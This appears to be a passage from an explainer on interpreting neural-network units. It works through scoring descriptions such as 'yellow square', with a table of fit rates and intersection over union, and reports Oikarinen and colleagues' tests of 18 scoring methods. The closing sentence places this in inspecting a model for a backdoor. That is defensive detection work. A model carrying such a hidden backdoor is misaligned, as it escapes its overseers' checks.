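A further step is to describe what a unit detects, for example by calling it a "yellow square unit". Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, examined 18 ways of scoring such descriptions. One common way is to look at the pictures that activate the unit most and count how many fit the description. Suppose a unit is active on exactly the ten pictures with a yellow square in a set of 100, and that 30 pictures contain something yellow, including those ten. Four of the ten squares are on stop signs. The scores would be:

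| Description | Active pictures that fit it | Fitting pictures that activate the unit | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Anything yellow | 100% | 33% | 0.33 |
| Yellow square on a stop sign | 40% | 100% | 0.40 |

The intersection over union, computed here over pictures instead of pixels, singles out "yellow square" as the right description because it compares the active pictures with the pictures that fit each description. If we checked only the active pictures, we couldn't distinguish "yellow square" from "anything yellow", since both descriptions fit all of them. Checking only the pictures that fit a description wouldn't rule out "yellow square on a stop sign", because those pictures are all active too.

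Oikarinen and colleagues turned this idea into two tests, one that randomly removes half of a correct description's labels and one that adds extra labels. A good score should fall in both cases. Only five of the 18 scores passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union, the F1 score and the area under the precision-recall curve. Even these measure only which inputs activate a unit. A unit could respond perfectly to yellow squares and have no influence on the model's predicted label, so the inspector would still need to patch the unit to find out whether the backdoor uses it.
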